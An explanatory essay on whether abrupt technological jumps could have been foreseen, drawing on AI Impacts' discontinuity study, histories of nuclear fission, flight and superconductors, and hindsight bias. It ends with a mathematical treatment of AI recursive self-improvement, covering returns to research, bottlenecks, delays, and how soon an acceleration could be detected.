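With the exponential baseline, only one of the four passes the ten-year threshold, and it is no longer a jump of over a century. The data don't show which baseline is right, because the 1941 record lies close to a straight line from 1911 to 1986, while the 1973 record lies close to the exponential.

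The number of jumps in ship size depends on the curve used as the trend. If growth was linear or exponential, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* finds eleven discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, and six in their displacement. It finds none if growth was hyperbolic. A hyperbolic curve also reduces the *Great Eastern*'s lead over the trend from about 400 years to 11 or 13. But that curve is useless for forecasting, because it predicts infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, and by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

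Bridges fall in between. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* reports eight discontinuities, five of which remained when the researchers used other straight lines for the trend.

The size of a jump depends on the metric. The Eiffel Tower was almost 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure still standing. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts could not show that they delivered explosive energy more cheaply. The first transatlantic cable was faster than a ship for short messages, but it took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

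Jumps were most common in what Grace calls product features, which are desirable qualities, such as a ship's size, that aren't the product's main purpose. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The Paris Gun, which the Germans used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. If so, its jump in altitude came mostly from a change in what people wanted.

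### Why this gives no simple base rate

A forecaster can use AI Impacts' results to estimate how likely a jump is in an ordinary trend. Of the 38 trends, 32% contained at least one large, clear jump. On average, 1.4% of new records were such jumps, and a trend had a 0.1% chance of one in any given year. Although these jumps were rare, they accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress.

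The researchers were looking for jumps, so these figures don't describe ordinary trends. They gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching the web for pictures of abrupt graphs and, as Discover reported, offering $50 to $500 for good examples. They kept the cases they could find data for, and about fifty suggestions remain unexamined. Four of the ten large jumps also come from three closely related trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

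However, when jumps are measured in years, even large improvements can count as small jumps in fast-moving fields. A 22% improvement is a ten-year jump where progress is 2% a year, but where performance doubles every year, a ten-year jump requires a thousandfold improvement. At the fastest rate METR has estimated for time horizons, a new AI model would need a horizon two trillion times as long as the last one's to make a ten-year jump. The study's two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in labelling images, had no ten-year jumps, but that is weak evidence that AI progress is smooth in any sense that people care about.

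Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. This link between jumps and later progress may be the more useful finding, but Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking. Some overlap is also built into the method, because AI Impacts switches to a new, faster trend only after two surprising records in a row, so a lasting speed-up tends to be counted first as a jump.

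### Looking for breaks in patents

Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, look for breaks in knowledge instead of performance. Each patent cites earlier ones, so the citations in a field form a network through which ideas pass. Their best measure scores a patent as

P × n/(1 + b + n),

where P is its persistence, meaning how much of its content survives in later patents, n is the number of main lines of development that meet in it, and b is the number of earlier patents it cites within the field. A high score goes to a patent that joined separate lines of work and shaped much of what followed.

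They first tested the measure on artificial networks that contained one planted breakthrough. It ranked the breakthrough among the top three patents in 96–99% of runs, but they had designed the breakthrough around much the same idea as the measure. Their one test on real patents is more informative. In about 33,600 patents on magnetic storage, they looked for the three behind the giant magnetoresistance sensor, which replaced the older type of reading head in hard disks in the late 1990s. The measure ranked the three patents 2nd, 5th and 11th, while a simple count of citations ranked them 1st, 19th and 76th.

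The new sensor roughly tripled the amount of data that fits on a square inch of disk. Storage density was already growing by about 35% a year, so the gain equalled less than four years of progress at that rate. Park and Magee accept that it was not statistically surprising, although the trend became steeper in the mid-1990s. AI Impacts' method would have missed this breakthrough, and the patent method would presumably miss the Paris Gun, which applied familiar knowledge on an unusual scale.

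The patent method also can't forecast breakthroughs, because it needs years of later citations. And it ranks patents without indicating where the breakthroughs stop. For example, a system for circulating air in a disk cabinet ranks 12th, just below the last of the three sensor patents.

### Describing a jump or forecasting it

The size of a discontinuity measures how far a record lay from a trend line that researchers drew later, not how surprised a well-informed person would have been at the time. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) separates these two questions and explains that AI Impacts mostly answered the first. Simulating a past forecaster is more subjective, because someone has to decide what that forecaster knew and how they would have reasoned.

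Later data can show what the trend was. Steamship speeds look linear now, but in 1919 they could equally have been exponential. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, made that year, came 351 years ahead of a linear trend in steamship speeds, but about 100 years ahead of an exponential trend fitted to the same records.

People at the time also often knew more than the graph shows. The second transatlantic cable was nearly as large an advance over the first as the first was over ships. But the first cable was very bad and failed within weeks, and the second worked about as well as other good cables of the day. Korzekwa points out that a forecaster in the early 1860s would have asked how soon someone would pay for another attempt.

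The George Washington Bridge is an even clearer case. According to Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC*, Ammann's 1924 design had a central span of about 3,500 feet. The record in 1929 was 1,850 feet, and at the earlier rate of growth, a span as long as Ammann's was more than a century away. Anyone who had seen the plans could have known it was coming within years.

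Forecasters can sometimes use physics to predict a jump. An unpowered missile has to leave at about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. The fastest planes in the record flew at under 300 knots in 1945, so the first missile with enough range was bound to be an enormous jump in speed. Grace argues that someone who tracked rocket speeds could have predicted it.

People today can also know things that people at the time did not. We now have complete lists of the world's tallest buildings and longest bridges, but perhaps nobody did in 1900. In the summer of 1945, perhaps nobody knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear programmes.

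### Nuclear energy

Physicists knew how much energy atoms held long before they knew how to release it. In 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy calculated that radioactive change gives off at least 20,000 times, and perhaps a million times, as much energy as any chemical change. From then on, a forecaster could have said that a nuclear explosive, if anyone ever built one, would be thousands of times as powerful as TNT, but would have had no basis for predicting when that would happen.

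By 1933 physicists could split light atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released more energy than the proton carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it produced. Rutherford was right about this process when he told a scientific meeting in Leicester in September 1933 that anyone who expected a source of power from it was "talking moonshine".

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. He realised that neutrons, discovered the year before, could enter a nucleus much more easily than protons could. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could keep a reaction going. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

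Szilard had identified the mechanism without knowing which element would work, or whether any would. He spent years on the wrong ones, including beryllium and indium. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that the patent was no longer worth keeping. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that neutrons had split uranium. In January Szilard cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

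Experts still disagreed in early 1939. By Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%. To settle the question, physicists needed to measure how many new neutrons a uranium atom released when it split. Several groups did so within months and found that it was more than one. Fermi's team started the first chain reaction in December 1942.

Building an atomic bomb then took an investment of about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, by Grace's figure. There were no weak early atomic bombs to form a gradual trend. A comment on the forum post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* suggests that uranium and plutonium were too scarce for the usual series of small trials.

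### Powered flight

In 1899 Wilbur Wright, a bicycle maker from Ohio, wrote to the Smithsonian Institution that human flight was possible and only a question of knowledge and skill. He had good reasons to think so, because Otto Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides in Germany, and in 1896 Samuel Langley's unmanned, steam-powered model had flown about a kilometre.

In 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright's glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. Octave Chanute, a leading authority on flight, assured them that their results were the best anyone had achieved, but Wilbur was not persuaded. In a 1908 speech in Paris, he recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years after that prediction, and Wilbur said he had distrusted all predictions since, including his own.

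In 1901 the Wrights still lacked reliable data on wings, full control of the glider in turns, an efficient propeller and a light engine. They tested some two hundred wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel that autumn and solved the control problem the next year. A forecaster who had listed these problems would have seen them solved one by one, but the Wrights' progress wasn't widely known, and Wilbur himself knew what the problems were and still got the date wrong. His forecast seems to have been based more on a disappointing summer than on the number of problems left.

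The flight of 1903 was a breakthrough but caused no jump in the transatlantic speed record, because the plane could fly only a few hundred metres. Its top speed was about 30 miles an hour, which ocean liners reached around 1909. Grace points out that even if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. By 1919 planes were much faster, so the record jumped by years of progress at once when they could fly far enough to cross. The date of this jump was fairly predictable, because the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the crossing before the war and several crews were ready to try as soon as the war ended.

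### High-temperature superconductors

In the early 1980s, both the trend and the theory gave physicists reason to be pessimistic about finding superconductors that worked at higher temperatures. The record had stood at 23.2 K since 1973, and most physicists thought the accepted explanation of superconductivity, the BCS theory of 1957, ruled out anything much above 30 K.

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, began searching for superconductors among metal oxides in 1983. The choice was unpromising because most oxides conduct electricity badly, although a few were known to superconduct at low temperatures. In 1986 they found one that began to superconduct at about 30 K. They cautiously titled their paper "Possible High Tc Superconductivity".

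Their material was only slightly ahead of the trend, and hardly ahead of the exponential baseline. It mattered because it opened a new class of materials and cast doubt on the supposed limit. Paul Chu's group in Houston then found that squeezing the material raised its superconducting temperature considerably. The group reasoned that replacing lanthanum with a smaller atom might have a similar effect, and in early 1987 it reached 93 K using yttrium, working with colleagues in Alabama. By April 1988, Physics Today's *The Tc to Beat is 125 K* reported three or four more new oxides above 80 K.

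In 1985 there was little reason to forecast any of this. By the end of 1986, someone who knew about the pressure experiments had reason to expect a higher record soon, even though extending the trend line still gave less than 36 K for 1987.

Extending the new, faster trend would not have been reliable either. AI Impacts estimates that the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 K a year after 1986, but its series runs to 2015 and ends with hydrogen sulphide, which superconducts at high temperatures only under enormous pressure. At ordinary pressure, the record had hardly risen since 1993. Physicists still had no agreed theory of the new oxides that they could use to decide where to look next.

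### Two errors of hindsight

Knowing how these stories ended can make the signs look plainer than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. He gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the war ended. Each of four other groups read that a different one of the outcomes had happened. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

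| Outcome | Estimate without knowing the ending | Estimate by those told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

In Fischhoff's experiment, people who were told how an account ended rated that ending 15 to 23 points more likely than people who had not been told, whichever ending they were given. Being told an ending also changed which facts in the account they judged relevant. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, or as other students who didn't know it would. They still gave the reported ending too high a probability.

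Historians also choose their cases knowing how they turned out, a problem that Fischhoff's students did not have. Szilard's patent is famous because uranium turned out to sustain a chain reaction. If no element had, historians would have little reason to mention the patent, and Rutherford's remark would seem sensible. Testing whether Szilard's kind of reasoning is reliable would require a list of everyone who reasoned that way, including those whose ideas came to nothing.

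Widespread surprise at an advance doesn't prove that nobody could have predicted it. Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* describes an American committee of eminent scientists that in 1940 judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against little more than one pound for existing engines. A German jet aircraft had already flown in August 1939, and within a year of the committee's judgment the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The committee's surprise shows that it was badly informed, but it doesn't show what British and German engineers could have predicted.

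Secrecy makes this mistake easier to make. The people who know most about a coming technology often have military or commercial reasons to keep quiet, so the public record contains more forecasts from sceptics than from them.

Rosenberg rejects the idea that earlier generations simply failed to see the obvious. The president of IBM saw no large market for computers in 1949, but the computers he knew filled a room and relied on thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He was roughly right about those machines, but he didn't foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

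### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

Karl Popper thought that part of this problem was a matter of logic. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict by scientific methods what we will know in the future, because working out a future discovery today would mean making it today. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it.

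The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with the wheel. Someone in the Stone Age who predicted the wheel would have to explain what a wheel is, and by explaining it they would have invented it.

Popper's argument holds for the content of a discovery. But a forecaster can often describe what an invention will do without knowing how it will work, for example by predicting that in twenty years a chip will hold a thousand times as many transistors. Szilard could describe a chain reaction without naming the element, and an observer of rockets could give the speed of an intercontinental missile without designing its engines. Popper accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under given conditions, but he rejected the belief that history as a whole follows laws.

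The reply still needs a reason to expect the unknown invention to arrive. If that reason is a trend, it faces Popper's second argument, which fits this subject better than his first. He argued that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, so it is not a law. His example was population growth, which he said could continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade. He wrote this before the birth rates behind the population hyperbola of 1960 began their long fall.

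Forecasters are also limited in what they can describe in advance. In 1900, before anyone had discovered the atomic nucleus, a forecaster could have imagined an explosive a thousand times as powerful as TNT, but would have had no measurements to support the idea. By 1903, measurements of radium gave such a forecast some support, and by 1934 Szilard could state the condition that would make such an explosive possible.

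Forecasting a capability is also not enough to forecast its use. According to Rosenberg, Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first saw no point in patenting the laser because light had never mattered to telephone companies. They would have had to anticipate optical fibre as well to see the laser's importance.

### Would there be a warning?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, argues that people should not expect an agreed signal before AI matches human abilities. He draws on an experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. He thinks people who smell smoke look to others to judge whether reacting would be embarrassing. In his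 view, a fire alarm works mainly by removing that embarrassment, and he sees nothing that would do the same for advanced AI.

He also cites Fermi and Wilbur Wright as evidence. If even people who were about to succeed thought success was remote, the public can't expect clear warning from experts. Experts tend to judge difficulty by how hard the problem feels with their present tools, and it may feel hard until shortly before someone solves it.

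These examples are weaker evidence than they look. Yudkowsky picked them because the experts were wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often experts are wrong. Fermi's 10% estimate was also not a confident denial. He took the possibility seriously enough to start measuring neutrons almost at once, which was sensible given how large the consequences could be.

Katja Grace, who reported the AI Impacts results, disputes Yudkowsky's fire alarm comparison in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She argues that people worry about many dangers, such as climate change, without any such alarm, and that they change their minds through ordinary evidence and argument. She also doubts that embarrassment explains as much inaction as he suggests.

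The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed several warning signs in 2020, including fully self-driving cars and AI systems that could formulate their own learning problems. Such a list is useful only if people agree beforehand on what counts as each sign and how they will respond. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but people still disagree about whether they are fully self-driving.

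The history of nuclear fission suggests that experts can agree on a result long before they agree on its consequences. Physicists in several countries confirmed that uranium could be split within weeks of the news from Berlin. A British government committee did not conclude that a bomb was feasible until the summer of 1941, and the first one exploded four years later.

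## What growth follows when a technology speeds up its own improvement?

Engineers design new computer chips on computers, and AI developers use AI systems to write code for their next AI systems. Each improvement helps people make the next one. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The phrase now usually means a period in which AI does the research on AI and years of progress take months or less. Such an explosion isn't guaranteed, because progress in a technology that helps improve itself may speed up, stay steady or slow down, depending on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how much harder the next one is.

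### Does growth reach infinity?

Let A be the present level of the technology and f(A) the rate at which it improves, so that dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time dA/f(A), just as a short distance takes a time equal to the distance divided by the speed. Adding up these times gives the wait until A becomes infinite:

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from the present level A₀ to infinity.

Ord derives his condition from this integral. As long as f(A) stays above zero, A reaches infinity in a finite time if the integral is finite, and never does otherwise.

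Under the rule f(A) = kA^p, the time for A to grow from A₀ to infinity is A₀^(1−p)/(k(p − 1)) when p is above 1, and infinite otherwise. Every power rule that gives faster growth than an exponential therefore reaches infinity at a finite date, as the population hyperbola of 1960 did. The rule f(A) = A log A also gives faster growth than an exponential, but A never becomes infinite. The time needed to climb from A₀ to a higher level A₁ is log log A₁ − log log A₀, which rises very slowly with A₁ but has no upper limit. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

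The table compares four rules by how long each doubling takes, in arbitrary units of time, starting from A = 2.

| Rate of improvement | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Infinite |
| A log A | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.10 | Infinite |
| A (log A)² | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.013 | 1.44 |
| A² | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |

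If A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, its doubling times shrink roughly like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and the sum of that series eventually passes any number. The first thousand doublings take ten times as long as the first one, and the first million take twenty times as long.

Ord suggests how such a rule could arise. If each AI researcher's productivity rises in proportion to log A, where A is the number of researchers, then their total output is proportional to A log A. He accepts that this case is narrow, since the result would no longer hold if researchers duplicated even a little of each other's work.

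Shrinking doubling times don't imply a singular date, when the growing quantity would become infinite. If something grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and its growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, it eventually outgrows every exponential but is still finite at every date. The superexponential curves fitted to AI time horizons also implied more than the data covered. Ord's integral runs to infinity, so no finite record can settle whether its value is finite. A forecaster who names a singular date is assuming the shape of f far beyond the data.

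A singular date can also result from the choice of measure. For example, a machine's average working time between failures goes to infinity as the machine's accuracy approaches 100%, even though perfect accuracy is only a finite improvement. Ord points out that METR's time horizon resembles this measure. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like METR's, and an AI could reach it while still lacking other abilities, such as learning continually from experience. Taking the logarithm of a measure doesn't move a singular date, because the logarithm goes to infinity on the same date. But it can turn exponential growth into a straight line, so whether progress looks faster than exponential may depend only on the scale.

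### Research effort and harder ideas

Economists who study growth put more detail into f. They use the idea production function, a rule for how fast research improves a technology. Chad Jones's version is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where L is the amount of research effort and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers working at once produce only 62% more, because some of them make the same discoveries. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. (Philippon's φ, in the debate about productivity, is 1 − β.)

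Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. If research effort stays constant and β is positive, growth slows as A rises. Steady growth therefore requires more and more research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort goes with λ/β doublings of the technology. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter r.

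While people do the research, r affects the speed of progress but can't cause an explosion, because L depends on how many researchers someone hires. Full automation changes this. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given number of chips can do. If AI systems do all the research, then L = CA, where C is the computing power available for running them. Putting this into the rule gives

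dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C is constant, this is the earlier rule kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when the ratio λ/β exceeds 1. Most of the literature calls this ratio r, but Ord uses r for the exponent p.

When efficiency doubles, so does the automated workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ. But ideas have also become harder to find, so the next doubling requires 2^β times as much research output as the last one did. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1 (λ > β), the doublings get shorter by a constant factor, so an unlimited number of them fit into a finite time. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI systems do all the work.

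In this model the AI workers become cheaper and more numerous, but not more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and thinks the model may give a lower bound, since automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### How large is r?

Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and twenty colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, applied this model to AI in a September 2026 paper. According to the summary in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people do frontier AI research, while automation could add the equivalent of millions because a developer can run many copies of the same system. According to a Chinese news report on the paper, 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, central estimates of r from three areas of AI research lie between about 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all of the research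 and returns stayed in that range, progress could become ten times as fast in about a year and a half.

This calculation uses Li and colleagues' central values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the last. The other rows of the table use different values of r but keep β and the first doubling time the same.

| r | Each doubling, relative to the last | Progress ten times as fast after | Infinity after |
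|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 121% | Never | Never |
| 1.00 | 100% | Never | Never |
| 1.20 | 87% | 31 months | 34 months |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.90 | 53% | 8.7 months | 9.6 months |
| 2.09 | 46% | 7.6 months | 8.4 months |

The top and bottom rows use the ends of the 90% interval for one of the published estimates, 0.727 to 2.094. That estimate is therefore compatible with both progress that slows after full automation and an explosion in under nine months. Chan and his colleagues treat the infinite values as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction.

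Li and colleagues fit a distribution to the interval and find a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait until infinity is 17 months, with a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten. The average wait is infinite because the wait grows without limit as r approaches 1, even though an explosion is certain whenever r is above 1. A forecast that gave only the median date would leave out both the possibility of a much longer wait and the 26% chance of no explosion.

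The interval is wide because the inputs are rough. When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of both. Most estimates of efficiency growth run from threefold to tenfold a year, measured by the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while effort only doubled, r would be log 10/log 2, or 3.3. If efficiency grew threefold and effort grew as fast as the stock of chips, r would be 0.9.

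These series also grew together, which is the same problem Nordhaus found with learning and production. Cunningham and colleagues review some work estimating that efficiency rises only 1.5-fold a year for small training runs but 2.5-fold at the largest scale. If much of the improvement came from having bigger computers to try ideas on, the historical ratio overstates the gains that more research alone would have produced. The model needs the value of r with computing power held fixed, which would then be lower.

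The central value of λ, 1.40, is also odd. It implies that doubling the researchers would multiply their output by 2.6, whereas duplicated work should keep λ below 1. Whether an explosion happens depends only on the ratio r, but its speed depends on the separate values of λ and β. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, β would be 0.72, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and growth would reach infinity in 26 months instead of 19.

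### Bottlenecks in the loop

The strongest doubts about the threshold concern whether more AI workers would lead to more research. AI research needs chips to run experiments as well as researchers to design them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to final training runs. If a million automated researchers had to share today's chips, they might spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

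According to Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three factors exceeds 1: the returns parameter r, the percentage rise in research effort for each 1% rise in AI capability, and the percentage rise in capability for each 1% rise in software efficiency. The simple model sets the last two factors to 1. Suppose instead that a 1% larger workforce raises total research effort by only a third of 1%, because experiments account for the rest. In one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. r would then have to exceed 3, which is higher than every value in the table.

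Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them. If the computing power needed per experiment fell as quickly as that needed for AI labour, total effort would again rise in proportion to A, and the threshold would return to 1. Nobody knows how far that holds. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental computing power in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

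According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Chan and his colleagues accept that limits on hardware, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could prevent or halt an intelligence explosion. They also expect physical limits to push r below 1 eventually. An explosion is still possible, but this means r is not constant, so a value estimated from the past decade may not hold for the next.

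A feedback loop can also speed up progress for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computing needs to zero, the other process still needs as much as before, so efficiency can at most double. During that doubling, progress may accelerate exactly as it would in an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result with little computation, such as in making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network, which take a lot of computing power to test.

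### What a delay does to the singular date

In a differential equation, each gain feeds back at once. In practice, someone has to train, test and deploy an improved AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. It may be decades if the improvement is a new way of making chips, months if it is a better training method, and seconds if it is a change to the software that connects a model to its tools.

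If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, growth in continuous time reaches infinity after one unit of time. If A instead rises by A² at the end of each turn, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million, and then a fourteen-digit number. If every turn takes at least a minute, a year contains a limited number of turns and each adds a finite amount, so A remains finite however steep f is.

A can reach infinity by a definite date only if the turns get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. If they do, the size of the gains hardly matters, and adding 1 to A at every turn would be enough. Ord gives two examples that show how much more the length of the turns matters than the gains. In the first, the nth turn takes a time 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite by a definite date, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite sum.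 In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A, yet A becomes infinite in a finite time.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a loop in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on the chips they design, and their first doubling of chip speed takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. But if building a new generation of chips takes at least a month no matter how fast the designers think, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months. Every later doubling takes one month, so growth is exponential from then on.

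Ord thinks a lower limit on the generation time is likely, and he sketches the growth that would follow. Progress starts as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time shrinks and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its limit, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential, which later flattens as the technology nears some ceiling. A hyperbola might fit the middle part of this path very well and still give a false date for its end.

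Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the idea production function. They assume that an improved AI system joins the research workforce only after D months. In any period of D months, the workforce therefore consists of systems that existed when the period began, so it can make only finite progress. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singular date for every value of r. The proof doesn't cover a loop in which some other improvement feeds back immediately.

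Growth that a delay keeps finite can still be fast. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r in every period of length D. With a delay of three months and r at 1.39, the logarithm doubles in a little over six months, which is the time A would take to go from a millionfold increase to a trillionfold one. Ord notes that AI research running steadily at ten times its human pace would bring a decade of ordinary progress each year without any explosion in the mathematical sense.

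Developers could also slow the loop by assigning part of the automated workforce to other work, such as safety research. In Li and colleagues' model, assigning a constant share would only postpone the singular date. To turn the explosion into exponential growth, the share would have to keep rising, reaching 47% when A is 10 times its present level and 85% when A is 1,000 times its present level.

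### How soon would acceleration show?

Li and colleagues devised a test that counts how many randomly timed improvements an observer must see to tell accelerating growth from exponential growth. In accelerating growth, each improvement multiplies the average wait for the next by e^(−ℓ).

An observer struggles to tell the two hypotheses apart because a single random wait typically differs from the average by as much as the average itself. Early on, the hypotheses predict almost the same waits, so the first few observations provide almost no evidence. After k improvements, the predicted averages differ by a factor of e^(kℓ), and for small differences the evidence in one wait is proportional to (kℓ)². Summing over n waits gives about ℓ²n³/3. A fixed level of confidence therefore requires n³ to be proportional to 1/ℓ², which gives n ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3) for a 5% risk of error.

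By that time, the remaining share of the originally expected wait is e^(−ℓn), or about exp(−3.19 × ℓ^(1/3)). Under this cube-root law, making progress less lumpy lengthens the warning only slowly.

When r is 1.39, ℓ is 0.39 times the logarithm of the factor by which each improvement multiplies A. For improvements of 1%, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.00995, or 0.0039. The formula then gives 129 improvements, and the exact answer is 130. After 130 improvements, A has grown by a factor of 1.01^130, or 3.6, so the observer can recognise the acceleration with 60% of the expected time left. The table gives Li and colleagues' exact results for four sizes of improvement. All four start at the same pace of progress, equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months.

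| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Growth in A by then | Expected time until then | Expected time left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 33% |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 1% |

If each improvement is a doubling, progress is already more than ten times as fast as at the start by the time the observer can be confident, so the speedup would be obvious without a statistical test.

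Besides knowing the original pace and the exact strength of the acceleration, the observer has other advantages. All the improvements are the same size, and the acceleration begins with the first observation, whereas a real one would begin at some unknown point in a longer record. The observer also makes only one decision. Someone who repeated the test after every improvement would raise more false alarms, so they would need to require stronger evidence. If the observer knew only that ℓ was above zero, no fixed number of improvements would be enough to detect the acceleration, because a very weak one looks just like exponential growth.

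A company may see hundreds of small gains in its own records, while the public sees only a few finished models a year. Bundling the gains into releases can only delay detection by outsiders, because no summary of the same record can beat the limits in the table. Li and colleagues add that nobody can say what counts as one improvement in reality, so we don't know which row of the table applies to AI.

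In this model, even if r is known exactly, the remaining time stays uncertain by the same percentage all the way to the end. With doubling-sized improvements, the remaining time averages 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. A government that needed twelve months to prepare and wanted a 95% chance of finishing in time would have to start while doublings still took at least 5.6 months. In the example, doublings take 4.5 months at the outset, so even a government that started then would have less than a 95% chance.

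Studying the feedback loop directly may reveal an acceleration before it shows in the trend line. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees faster progress, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies are spending more. The number depends on how much AI contributes to research, which companies can measure directly.

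### Is the loop already running?

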